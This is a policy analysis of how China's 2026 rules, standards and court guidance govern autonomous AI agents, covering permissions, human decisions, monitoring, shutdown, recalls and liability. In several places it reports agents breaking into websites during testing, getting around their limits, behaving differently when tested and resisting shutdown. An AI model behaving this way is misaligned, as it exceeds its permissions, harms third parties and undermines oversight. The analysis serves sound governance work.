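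The effect of a four-hour reporting deadline depends heavily on when the clock starts. OpenAI's agent intruded into the Australian health website in June, but OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in August and reported it in September. A four-hour deadline running from discovery would have removed most of the delay between discovery and reporting, but only better monitoring could have shortened the time to discovery.

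The answer that Cowhig reproduces also distinguishes between the government knowing about an incident and the public knowing, a distinction that doesn't depend on the exact deadlines. Its example is China's algorithm registry, where companies submit security self-assessments that outsiders can't read. Confidential reporting may be enough for a hosted agent, because the regulator can go to the one company able to switch it off. With an open-weight model, the thousands of people running copies need to act, and they can't disable a dangerous agent if nobody has told them about it.

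## China's other rules on autonomous agents

Framework 3.0 is voluntary, so it gives regulators no legal power to act on reports of dangerous agents. Three other Chinese documents from spring 2026 are relevant to agents. The Implementation Opinions of 8 May cover agents in general, a set of interim measures regulates AI services that behave like a human companion, and a set of trial rules covers ethics review. Some commentators describe the Opinions as binding law, apparently confusing them with the companion measures.

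### The Implementation Opinions

The CAC issued the Implementation Opinions together with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, ten of the 38 numbered points deal with security and governance, and 19 describe uses that the three agencies want to promote, from grading homework to dispatching electricity.

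In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official described the Opinions as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for agents, new smart devices and similar products to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027. The official also listed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and out-of-control behaviour as risks of giving agents extensive autonomy and access. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

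The agencies define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act by itself. This is narrower than the international definition, which arguably includes a thermostat. A chatbot that only writes text doesn't meet the Chinese definition because it doesn't act. The memory requirement is less clear. An agent that starts each task afresh has no long-term memory, but it does remember the current task, and TC260's risk clause counts both kinds as memory. This vagueness does little harm in a policy document, but a binding rule would have to define memory more precisely.

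The Opinions also use the word "agent" more broadly than Framework 3.0 does, to include "embodied agents" that clean, work in warehouses, look after the elderly or help in disasters. Framework 3.0 puts such machines in a separate category, embodied AI, with its own risks, such as blinded sensors and injuries.

In point 2, the agencies call for tools to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's "non-compliant behaviour", the term in Sinocism's bilingual text. In the earlier bank example, the gateway would detect a payment to an account the customer never mentioned (discover), hold it and ask an employee (intervene), refuse it (block), and restore the agent's memory to a copy from before the fault (recover). The call appears in the part on technical foundations, next to research on agent frameworks. The agencies want such tools developed but do not order the bank to install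 them.

### Three kinds of decision

Point 6 divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make by itself. The agencies want clear boundaries between the three but don't assign any particular decision to any of them. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans, and point 6 answers none of these questions. One possible division for the office agent and the bank agent would be:

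| Who decides | Office agent | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Whether to delete the only copy of a contract | Whether to close an account |
| The agent, once authorised | Whether to email a file to a supplier | Whether to pay a new recipient |
| The agent by itself | Which folder a price list belongs in | How to explain a bank charge |

Users also keep the right to know about the decisions an agent makes on its own, and the final say over them. A user can have the final say over such a decision if she can reverse it afterwards. If the agent had to wait for her consent, the decision would hardly be its own. The employee can move a misfiled price list, so her agent may choose the folder. She can't take back a leaked password, so on this reading the agent should never decide by itself to send files outside the company. The agencies don't set out this test, but it would give developers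 a workable way to sort decisions.

A second difficulty is deciding what an authorisation covers. If a customer tells the bank agent to "pay my bills", the bank has to interpret whether that includes a bill ten times the usual size, or one from a company she has never dealt with. Point 6 requires the agent to stay within the authorisation, so a vague one gives it wide discretion.

It is also unclear who counts as the user. If the bank's monitor pauses a suspicious transfer and the customer insists on making it, the customer could claim the final say as the owner of the money, and the bank could claim it as the operator of the agent. The agencies make point 6 subject to law, public morals and ethics. That settles the dispute if a law requires the bank to stop the payment, but not if the bank is acting only out of caution.

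China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require services to offer an option to turn off personalised recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules. An inspector can check compliance by opening the app and looking for the option. To make a user's "final say" over an agent's decisions checkable in the same way, someone would have to specify which decisions the agent must report, how soon, and how the user can reverse them.

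### Sensitive sectors

Under point 11, controls are stricter or looser depending on where people use an agent and what effects it could have. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses are permissible and apply measures such as filing (registration with a regulator), testing and product recalls. For low-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, reporting of information, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

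The agencies do not list the sensitive sectors, but Forkast, a news site, names healthcare, finance, transport, the courts and public security, and describes filing and testing in these sectors as mandatory. City News Service also gave healthcare and public safety as examples of sectors with recalls. The agencies mention healthcare, transport, media and public security together in point 3, but there they only support writing mandatory standards. They include finance and the courts among the uses they want to promote.

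These guesses are reasonable, and Geopolitechs also expects much stricter filing, testing and auditing for agents that assess financial risk, diagnose patients or help judges. But a hospital can't tell from point 11 whether it has to file its agent, with whom or by when. An agent that sorts a hospital's patient records is even harder to classify, because it does office work in what is probably a sensitive sector. The stricter treatment seems more likely, since potential impact is one of the two criteria.

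### What took effect on 15 July

The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, the rules on human-like companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Some commentators mistakenly say the Opinions became binding on that date. According to the heading of the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, five government bodies issued the measures as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they did.

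The July date cannot be the Opinions' commencement date, because Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported it on 10 April, four weeks before the Opinions came out. The Opinions have no commencement date. They are easy to confuse with the measures because all three agencies behind the Opinions were also among the five behind the measures.

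The two documents also differ in legal form. The measures are a departmental rule, issued by numbered order and based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, among others. In Chinese official usage, an "opinion" (意见) sets out views on an important question and ways of handling it. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule can establish warnings and limited fines as penalties, but a lower-ranking policy document can't establish any. The Opinions contain no penalty clause.

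Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) therefore correctly calls them high-level opinions that prepare for regulation. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, calls them "guidelines", which also fits.

| Document | Issued by | In force | What it can compel |
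|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics rules (trial) | Ten departments | 2 April 2026 | Ethics review where the rules require it |
| Human-like AI measures | Five bodies | 15 July 2026 | Duties on providers of emotional companions |
| Implementation Opinions | Three agencies | No date | Nothing from companies directly |
| Framework 3.0 | TC260 | No date | Nothing from companies directly |

The Opinions still matter to officials because they set tasks for the agencies' staff. In the Q&A, the CAC's official said the next steps would be to draw up supporting policies and set up joint working arrangements between the agencies. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan also called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. If regulators turn point 11 into a rule, it could bind hospitals.

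The government can also intervene in the agent business without agent-specific rules. China Policy reports that just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The office's power depends on who owns a company, not on how its agents behave.

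### Companion agents and ethics review

The human-like AI measures apply to services for the public in China that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the main duties as content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and stronger protection for minors and elderly users. Services without continuing emotional interaction, such as automated customer service, are treated separately.

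The bank agent would normally count as customer service, and the office agent isn't a companion either. The measures would apply to an AI friend that chats with lonely pensioners every evening and orders their groceries, because it offers companionship. But the duties that Latham & Watkins list are mostly about the relationship, and they don't include a spending limit. The rules on emotional influence may help if the agent talks a customer into buying something expensive, but probably won't if it misreads a shopping list and orders far too much food.

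The Chinese documents overlap most on emotional dependence. Point 5 of the Opinions warns of addiction and dependence among minors and the elderly. TC260 lists emotional dependence and manipulation among the risks of embodied AI (2.2.2(c)), along with unclear responsibility after an accident. Binding rules as well as voluntary guidance address emotional dependence, but no binding rule yet covers the three kinds of decision, which matter more for an agent with access to money or files.

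The ethics rules apply at an earlier stage. Ten government departments issued the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial) on 2 April 2026, with immediate effect. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun describe the measures as turning abstract ethical principles into procedural thresholds that organisations can meet and others can check (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). The agencies' plan for agents also requires policy to fit in with ethics review.

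For agents, ethics review mainly adds a chance to ask questions before anything has gone wrong. A review committee could ask the developer of a hospital agent which decisions doctors will keep and who can switch it off. China's 2023 general rules on ethics review already require a second opinion from outside experts on research into highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. Ethics review can't replace checks on the agent in use, because a committee reviews a plan and the agent may gain new tools and permissions long after the plan was approved.

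### Permissions and human decisions

The table compares the two documents that cover agents in general. The entries for Framework 3.0 come from its principles and risk clauses and from official summaries. Appendix 2, on managing agents' risks, may be more specific.

| Control | Framework 3.0 | Implementation Opinions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Hijacked credentials, impersonation, excessive authorisation | Agents must stay within the user's authorisation | TC260 also questions the authorisation itself |
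| Human decision | AI always under human control | Three kinds of decision, user's final say | The Opinions are more specific |
| Testing | Matched to a risk grade; models may cheat | Stricter in sensitive sectors | TC260 considers the model's intelligence |
| Monitoring | Technical monitoring and risk warning | Anomaly detection and traceable records | Unexpected behaviour against non-compliant behaviour |
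| Stopping | Emergency response; warns of resistance to shutdown | Discover, intervene, block, recover | The Opinions assume that blocking works |
| Withdrawal | Safety measures up to a product's exit | Product recalls in sensitive sectors | A stage in a product's life against a regulator's measure |

Both documents oppose agents that exceed their permissions, but they treat overly broad permissions differently. The Opinions limit an agent to whatever the user has authorised, so if an employee carelessly gives an office agent access to every drive in the company, the agent can read all of them without exceeding its limit. TC260 is closer to the principle of least privilege. It lists excessive authorisation as a risk in itself (2.2.1(a)), so the careless grant is a problem even before the agent opens a file.

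TC260 also addresses stolen credentials and impersonation in more technical detail than the Opinions, which mainly propose infrastructure. Point 4 of the Opinions proposes platforms where agents would register with a digital identity and declare their capabilities, and where others could look up an agent's developer and any compliance certificates. A bank could use such a platform to check an unfamiliar agent that asks for a customer's balance.

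The Opinions cover human decisions in more detail than the Framework. In principle 1.5 of the Framework, TC260 insists that AI remain under human control but does not specify who makes which decisions. The two texts also protect different people. "Human control" could mean control by the operator, the regulator or people in general, whereas point 6 of the Opinions gives the user the final say. The user in the Hugging Face intrusion was OpenAI, so this right would not have helped Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have had to rely on points 7 and 10, in which the agencies call for guardrails and ways to intercept harmful behaviour.

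The documents could conflict over whether an agent may refuse its user's instructions. TC260 lists such refusals among the behaviours that deviate from expectations (2.1.1(d)), yet an agent should refuse if its user asks it to empty someone else's bank account. TC260 probably didn't have that kind of refusal in mind, because the clause begins with models that break rules to complete a task. The Opinions are clearer because they limit the user's authority to what the law and public morals allow.

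### Testing and monitoring

The two documents can put the same agent in different risk classes. The agencies list office work as an example of a low-risk field, so the office agent would need little more than self-assessment. TC260 also considers how intelligent a system is and how many people use it (principle 1.2), so an office agent with a very capable model, an unrestricted command line and ten million users could get a high grade. The high grade seems more appropriate, since some of OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their limits during routine spreadsheet work.

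The agencies want research into testing methods, third-party testing services, and mutual recognition of certificates and test results (points 8 and 12). Mutual recognition would save the bank from paying for the same test twice. It would also spread the effects of a poor test, because every organisation that accepts the certificate relies on the same result. The agencies do not mention models that recognise a test and behave differently, which TC260 mentions in Box 1. A company that followed only the Opinions might trust a good result without considering this possibility.

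TC260 also published a practical guide to deploying and using agents in July 2026, separate from the framework. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner based a checklist on it (PCPD, 2026). The steps include getting an agent's installation file from an official source and checking that nobody has altered it, both of which an inspector can verify.

The agencies want monitoring to detect "non-compliant" behaviour, while TC260 writes of behaviour that deviates from expectations. The difference matters in practice because checking for non-compliance requires a list of rules, whereas checking for deviation requires information about what the agent was supposed to do. If the office agent files all the company's contracts under "Miscellaneous", it breaks no rule but does something its owner would not expect. A criminal's agent that breaks into a website does exactly what he expects, so only a monitor that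 checks for non-compliance would flag it.

The agencies suggest using blockchain to keep verifiable records of agents' actions in key uses (point 7). A blockchain is a record that several parties hold copies of, so one party can't change it without the others noticing. This would make it harder for the bank to alter its log after an incident, but it wouldn't stop an agent from supplying a false entry.

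Both documents treat "supply chain security" as important, but the term has a different meaning in each. In point 9, the agencies use it to cover the models, interfaces and add-on tools that go into an agent, and they want companies to share warnings about them. TC260 covers flawed plug-ins under components (2.1.4(b)) and uses "supply chain" for foreign export controls that cut off chips, software and services (2.1.4(c)).

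### Stopping and withdrawal

The Q&A and Framework 3.0 use similar language on emergencies because it has a common origin. Xi Jinping called at a Politburo study session for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and the CAC's official quoted him in May. Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 contains the same three elements. The Q&A and the principle also use the same Chinese phrase, 行为失控, for behaviour going out of control. TC260's repetition is therefore better evidence of political agreement than of an independent judgement that these measures would work.

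The Opinions add recovery, which is easy to forget in an emergency plan. They omit locating the fault, a step included in 央视新闻's summary of Framework 3.0. The bank can hardly recover safely without knowing whether the fault is in the model, the memory or a tool. A company would do well to combine the two lists. The four steps, like principle 1.5, have no deadline or named decision-maker.

The documents differ more on whether an agent will resist being stopped. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think Americans who fear runaway agents assume that the agents have unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and access limits, and can shut agents down. The Opinions reflect this confidence, but four months later TC260's examples in Box 1 cast doubt on it.

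The experts still have a good point about limits that someone else enforces. For example, a bank can refuse payments above a credit ceiling no matter what the agent does to its own software. But OpenAI's agents also found ways around such limits, so a company has to test them before relying on them.

The Opinions go further on withdrawal than the framework's general principles by naming product recalls as a regulatory measure. In principle 1.3, TC260 distinguishes the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and system users. The Opinions also address distribution platforms, and in point 36 they propose promoting software stores for agents. Such stores can help with withdrawal because they can remove a faulty agent from sale within minutes and may know which customers have installed it.

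A recall depends on someone disclosing the defect. Point 14 proposes voluntary credit ratings for agent companies, with consequences for those that conceal information about defects. This could encourage developers to warn their customers early. It could also discourage disclosure if reporting a defect lowers the rating as much as concealing it, so the rating would need to treat prompt disclosure leniently.

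The agencies also encourage open-source agent projects (point 34) but do not discuss how anyone would recall what those projects release. TC260 acknowledges this difficulty for open models (2.1.1(b)). A regulator with the necessary powers could make a hospital stop using an agent built on a dangerous downloaded model, but the same model might still be running in offices, where the agencies expect companies to assess themselves.

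## How voluntary guidance comes to bind developers

A CCTV interviewer asked Wen Yuheng how a document without penalties could get companies to act. According to 央视新闻's transcript, he answered that regulators may judge companies against the framework, so it makes sense for companies to check themselves against it first. He added that companies that adopt the recommendations voluntarily gain standing in the market because users trust them more.

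Measuring an agent's access makes a difference only if someone has the power to act on the result. Suppose a regulator finds that a bank's agent has far more access than it needs. TC260's framework lists excessive authorisation as a risk, but the regulator can't impose a penalty on that basis. To act, it must show that the bank has also broken a binding rule, or withhold an approval that the bank needs. A court can also apply pressure if a victim sues. In each case, the framework matters only if the people who write the rule, assess the application or judge the case draw on it.

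The second answer is more convincing for business customers than for consumers. Someone who buys a phone with a built-in agent can't check whether the agent records where its memories came from. A bank can ask its supplier for a demonstration and write the controls into the purchase contract, which legally obliges the supplier to provide them. Some large buyers and sellers have already worked on common wording. Two of China's largest banks, ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China, helped draft TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to using AI safely that went out for comment in January, as did Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group.

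Other customers may not know what to ask for. 赖 and 黄 (2026) report in *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* that most industry users can't yet build their own defences for agents, while security firms still tend to sell them firewalls and detection tools.

### How a recommendation becomes a standard

A recommendation has to go through several stages before a company can break the law by ignoring it. A standards body plans a standard, drafters turn the recommendation into requirements that a tester can check, the public comments, and experts review the draft. Even then, most Chinese standards are voluntary. Under the Standardization Law, nobody may sell or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. A voluntary standard binds a company only if the company has promised to follow it or another rule requires it to.

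Labelling of AI-generated content is the best test so far of how voluntary guidance comes to bind developers. TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024. Four months later, according to Sheehan and Singer, it released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. Some of the planned labelling standards were final and in effect by October 2025, at most about 13 months after the framework was published.

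Some labelling was already mandatory before the framework existed, though. China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI has made or altered, had required it since January 2023. Labels also suit the regulators' usual priorities. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. A limit on which folders an agent can open doesn't help control such content, so it may take longer to become binding.

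Risk grading has moved more slowly. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 in September 2025, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a grading standard, and the draft appeared nearly ten months later. That is still fairly quick for a standard, but in that time agents went from a side issue to the main subject of the next framework.

### The standards for agents

Several standards on agents are at different stages. Only one of them would be mandatory.

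| Document | What it covers | Latest reported stage | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent interconnection series (GB/Z 185-2026) | Identity, discovery, interaction, tool calls | Published June 2026 | No |
| TC260 practice guide on agent interaction | Security between agents, and between agents and tools | Comments closed 12 August 2026 | No |
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Agents offered to the public | Project approved by late July 2026 | Yes, once in force |
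| Industry standards on tool protocols and agent interfaces | Security of MCP applications, types of interface | Plans out for comment by October 2026 | No |

TC260 opened its consultation on the practice guide on 29 July. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists identity authentication, access control and secure communication among the guide's subjects. If a company's office agent sends a file to a supplier's agent, for example, each side needs to know which agent it is dealing with and what that agent may open. USITO (2026), an association of American technology firms in China, says the guide addresses companies that provide agents and those that provide tools. It adds that TC260 issued a draft on AI browsers the same day.

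TC260's draft practice guide on AI agent interaction security will be advisory even in its final version, because TC260 describes its practice guides as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance. MLex calls it a draft standard, which overstates its force. Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) lists TC260 as processing comments on the draft since 12 August.

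The mandatory standard could change much more. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) describes it as the world's first mandatory standard on agent security. It is meant to turn broad red lines into testable technical requirements and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre lead the drafting. The risks that prompted it include leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and agents that stray from the user's intent, which are close to TC260's own categories.

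The standards administration had approved this project by late July, about seven weeks before Framework 3.0 came out, so the framework can't have caused it. The influence more likely comes from the people involved in both. The CAC oversees the standard and guided the framework, and the emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the framework with TC260. Developers can therefore read the framework as a rough preview of what the standard's drafters may ask for.

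The standards administration's notice (国家标准委, 2026) orders plans for 29 mandatory standards and lists this one first. It requires the responsible bodies to organise drafting, consultation and technical review, and to keep strict control of the timetable. No company can be found in breach of the standard until that work is finished. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) predicts that adoption will extend China's AI rules from content and training data to systems that act by themselves. However, the standard focuses on products and services for the public, so it would probably cover a bank's agent for customers but not one that only its staff use.

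The interconnection series is already available and consists of eight guidance documents according to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (科技日报, 2026), or seven according to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (赵, 2026). It gives agents identity codes and a common way to describe their abilities, find each other and call tools. Its main purpose is to let agents from different companies work together, but the shared identity system also makes it easier to trace which agent did what. No regulator requires companies to adopt the system, but those that want their agents to connect to everyone else's have a commercial reason to do so.

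In October, DoNews (2026) reported in *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* that the industry ministry had consulted on plans for further standards, including security requirements for applications that use the MCP tool protocol. These would be industry standards, which are voluntary under Chinese law.

### What regulators assess before release

The filing process gives regulators leverage because companies want permission to launch. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have interpreted this category broadly.

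The assessment follows a technical guide that TC260 published in February 2024, which had no legal force of its own. Companies had to assess themselves against each of the guide's requirements and submit the results with their application, so in practice they could not ignore it. The guide later became a voluntary national standard. It is probably the closest precedent for how parts of Framework 3.0 could come to bind developers without a change in the law.

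The 2024 guide is mostly about content. Assessors look at the sources of the training data, the model's answers and safeguards such as a channel for complaints. In one test, a person checks the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

An agent could meet all these thresholds and still pay the wrong person. The interim measures don't exempt agents, so a public agent that generates text is covered like any chatbot, but the assessment reveals little about its permissions, memory or tool calls. A company that builds its agent on an already filed model usually goes through a lighter local registration. Regulators might therefore examine the model underlying the bank's agent much more closely than the software that moves the money. Adding a few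 tests of the agent's actions to the assessment, such as the impossible task suggested earlier, would close much of this gap.

The measures don't cover systems that an organisation uses internally and doesn't offer to the public in China. This exempts the employee's office agent. It would also exempt a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running the agents internally, before any release. A check at release can't prevent harm that an agent causes during testing.

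### Liability in court

Courts can rule on harm caused by internal agents, because a victim can sue whether or not the service was public. *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (Supreme People's Court, 2026) sets out how judges should handle AI disputes. It took effect when it was published on 7 September, a week before Framework 3.0. China has no general AI statute, and the opinion's 24 articles apply existing law. In the commentary *规则转译*, Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, describes this as translating old rules for new situations.

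Under article 3, liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Suppose a logistics company's agent needs a price table from an online shop. The shop's website refuses access, so the agent breaks in and accidentally takes the site offline for a day, which costs the shop 200,000 yuan. To establish liability, the shop has to prove both that the agent caused the loss and that the logistics company or the agent's developer was at fault, for example by being careless.

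Judges are to weigh the setting, the agent's degree of autonomy, the transparency of the technology, and the possible risks and their reach. They also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage. The shop could argue that the developer knew agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, since TC260 had published that warning, and that a list of permitted websites would have been cheap. The developer might reply that it had supplied such a list and the logistics company had switched it off. The framework makes it harder for anyone to claim the danger was unforeseeable, even though it isn't law.

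The court includes autonomy among the factors in a provider's duty of care but doesn't specify whether greater autonomy raises or lowers that duty. The natural reading is that a more autonomous agent calls for more care, because its user has less chance to step in. A developer could still argue that nobody can predict everything a very autonomous agent does. Sun writes that high-risk uses such as medicine and finance raise the provider's duty of care, although liability still depends on fault. The provider of the bank's agent would then owe more care than the provider of an equally autonomous office agent.

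Sun explains that AI in physical form, such as a robot or self-driving car, comes under product liability, so its producer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. The same reasoning error could therefore lead to stricter liability in a warehouse robot than in an office agent.

Proving fault is difficult when the other side holds the evidence. According to Sun, judges can order the collection or preservation of evidence, and if a company refuses without good reason to hand over data it controls, judges can presume that the claimant is right. This gives companies a reason to keep the kind of log described earlier, and a complete log is also their best evidence that they were careful. The presumption may help a victim less if the company never recorded the agent's actions.

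The court covers harmful content in more detail than harmful actions. Under article 7, a provider whose model generates text that damages someone's reputation or privacy is liable if it fails to act after the victim notifies it. *技术不是“免责牌”* (姜, 2026), an account of the drafting in the court's own newspaper, adds that judges may also hold a provider liable without notice if it ignored an obvious infringement. Chinese courts have already ruled on false AI output, clearing the provider in one case and holding it liable in another. Notifying the provider can stop a chatbot from repeating a false accusation, but it doesn't help the online shop, whose website is already down.

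Developers of open models may face less risk of liability. *以人为本智能向善* (人民法院报, 2026) reports that judges may find no liability where someone supplies open-source code modules for free and has publicly explained their functions and security risks. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (央视新闻, 2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defended this by arguing that the supplier earns nothing and can't control what others do with the code. The provision appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether it would protect the developer of an open-weight model whose agent damaged the online shop. If it did, developers would have good reason to disclose risks but less reason to reduce them.

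Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, generally welcomes the opinion but finds that the standard for judging fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models are still too hard to apply. Both are central to cases about agents. Until courts rule on them, a developer can only guess which missing control would count as carelessness.

### Flexibility and its price

Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to its speed. TC260 has rewritten the framework every year, and after cases of models breaking out of test environments became public, it described such models within months. A mandatory standard drafted in 2024 would mostly have been about chatbots. Sheehan and Singer similarly see technical standards and evaluations as light-touch tools that experts can revise often, and they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.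 Fixed rules would also make it hard to achieve the dynamic balance between measures and risk that Wen favours.

Guidance that is easy to revise can also be hard to check. TC260's call for a rapid response is loose enough that a company that disables a faulty agent in a minute and one that takes a day can both say they follow the framework. Outsiders can't compare them because companies submit their security assessments confidentially. Sheehan and Singer also considered China's system for evaluating frontier risks less developed than the American one in 2025, so even a regulator with full access might have struggled to tell the two companies apart.

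Several of these gaps can apply to the same agent. A company may build an agent on a downloaded model, use it only internally, and give it access to payroll, customer records and servers. This agent needs no filing, the planned mandatory standard will probably not cover it, and the model's developer may be exempt from liability. The remaining control is the company's own liability, which applies only after the agent has harmed someone who can prove fault.

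The case for flexibility is much stronger for the choice of controls than for disclosure. Nobody knows which planning limit will suit next year's agents, so a detailed rule could soon be out of date. But whatever technology a company uses, it could publish how long it takes to disable an agent or how many incidents it had last year. Requiring companies to disclose such figures would take away little flexibility, and it would make Wen's second argument more realistic by giving users a reason to trust one company over another.

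### Evidence of adoption

The clearest reports of adoption concern the interconnection series, which came out three months before Framework 3.0. The software company Inspur told 科技日报 that it had verified the standards in real business settings, but it gave no test results. In December 2025 it became one of the first organisations to pilot the interconnection protocols, alongside Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom. Inspur, Huawei and Tsinghua also helped write the standards, so they were the most likely to adopt them. China Mobile's security system for agents, which 宜 describes as covering the whole life cycle of a task, also predates the framework. These examples suggest that large companies are willing to build agent controls, but not that the framework led them to do so.

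A more abrupt change came in early July, when the agent features of the AI assistants Doubao and Qwen went offline at the same time, according to a headline published alongside 祝 (2026), *智能体互联网从概念走向落地*, on the business news site Yicai. Users complained that the platforms had removed everything indiscriminately. The most likely explanation is the binding rules on human-like companions, which took effect on 15 July, because many of the "agents" on such apps are characters to chat with. If so, two of China's biggest AI companies withdrew a popular feature because of binding rules that had not yet come into force.

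Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a developer has followed the framework on permissions, memory or shutdown. A company may adopt these controls without saying so, and an announcement does not show that they were tested. Convincing evidence would be an outside test of an agent's permissions, or a published account of a drill in which staff disabled an agent and restored the service.

Enforcement would also appear in decisions that don't name the framework. A regulator might reject a filing because an agent has too much access, or a judge might treat a missing spending limit as fault. A lawsuit over an incident in late 2026 may well not be decided until 2027 or later.
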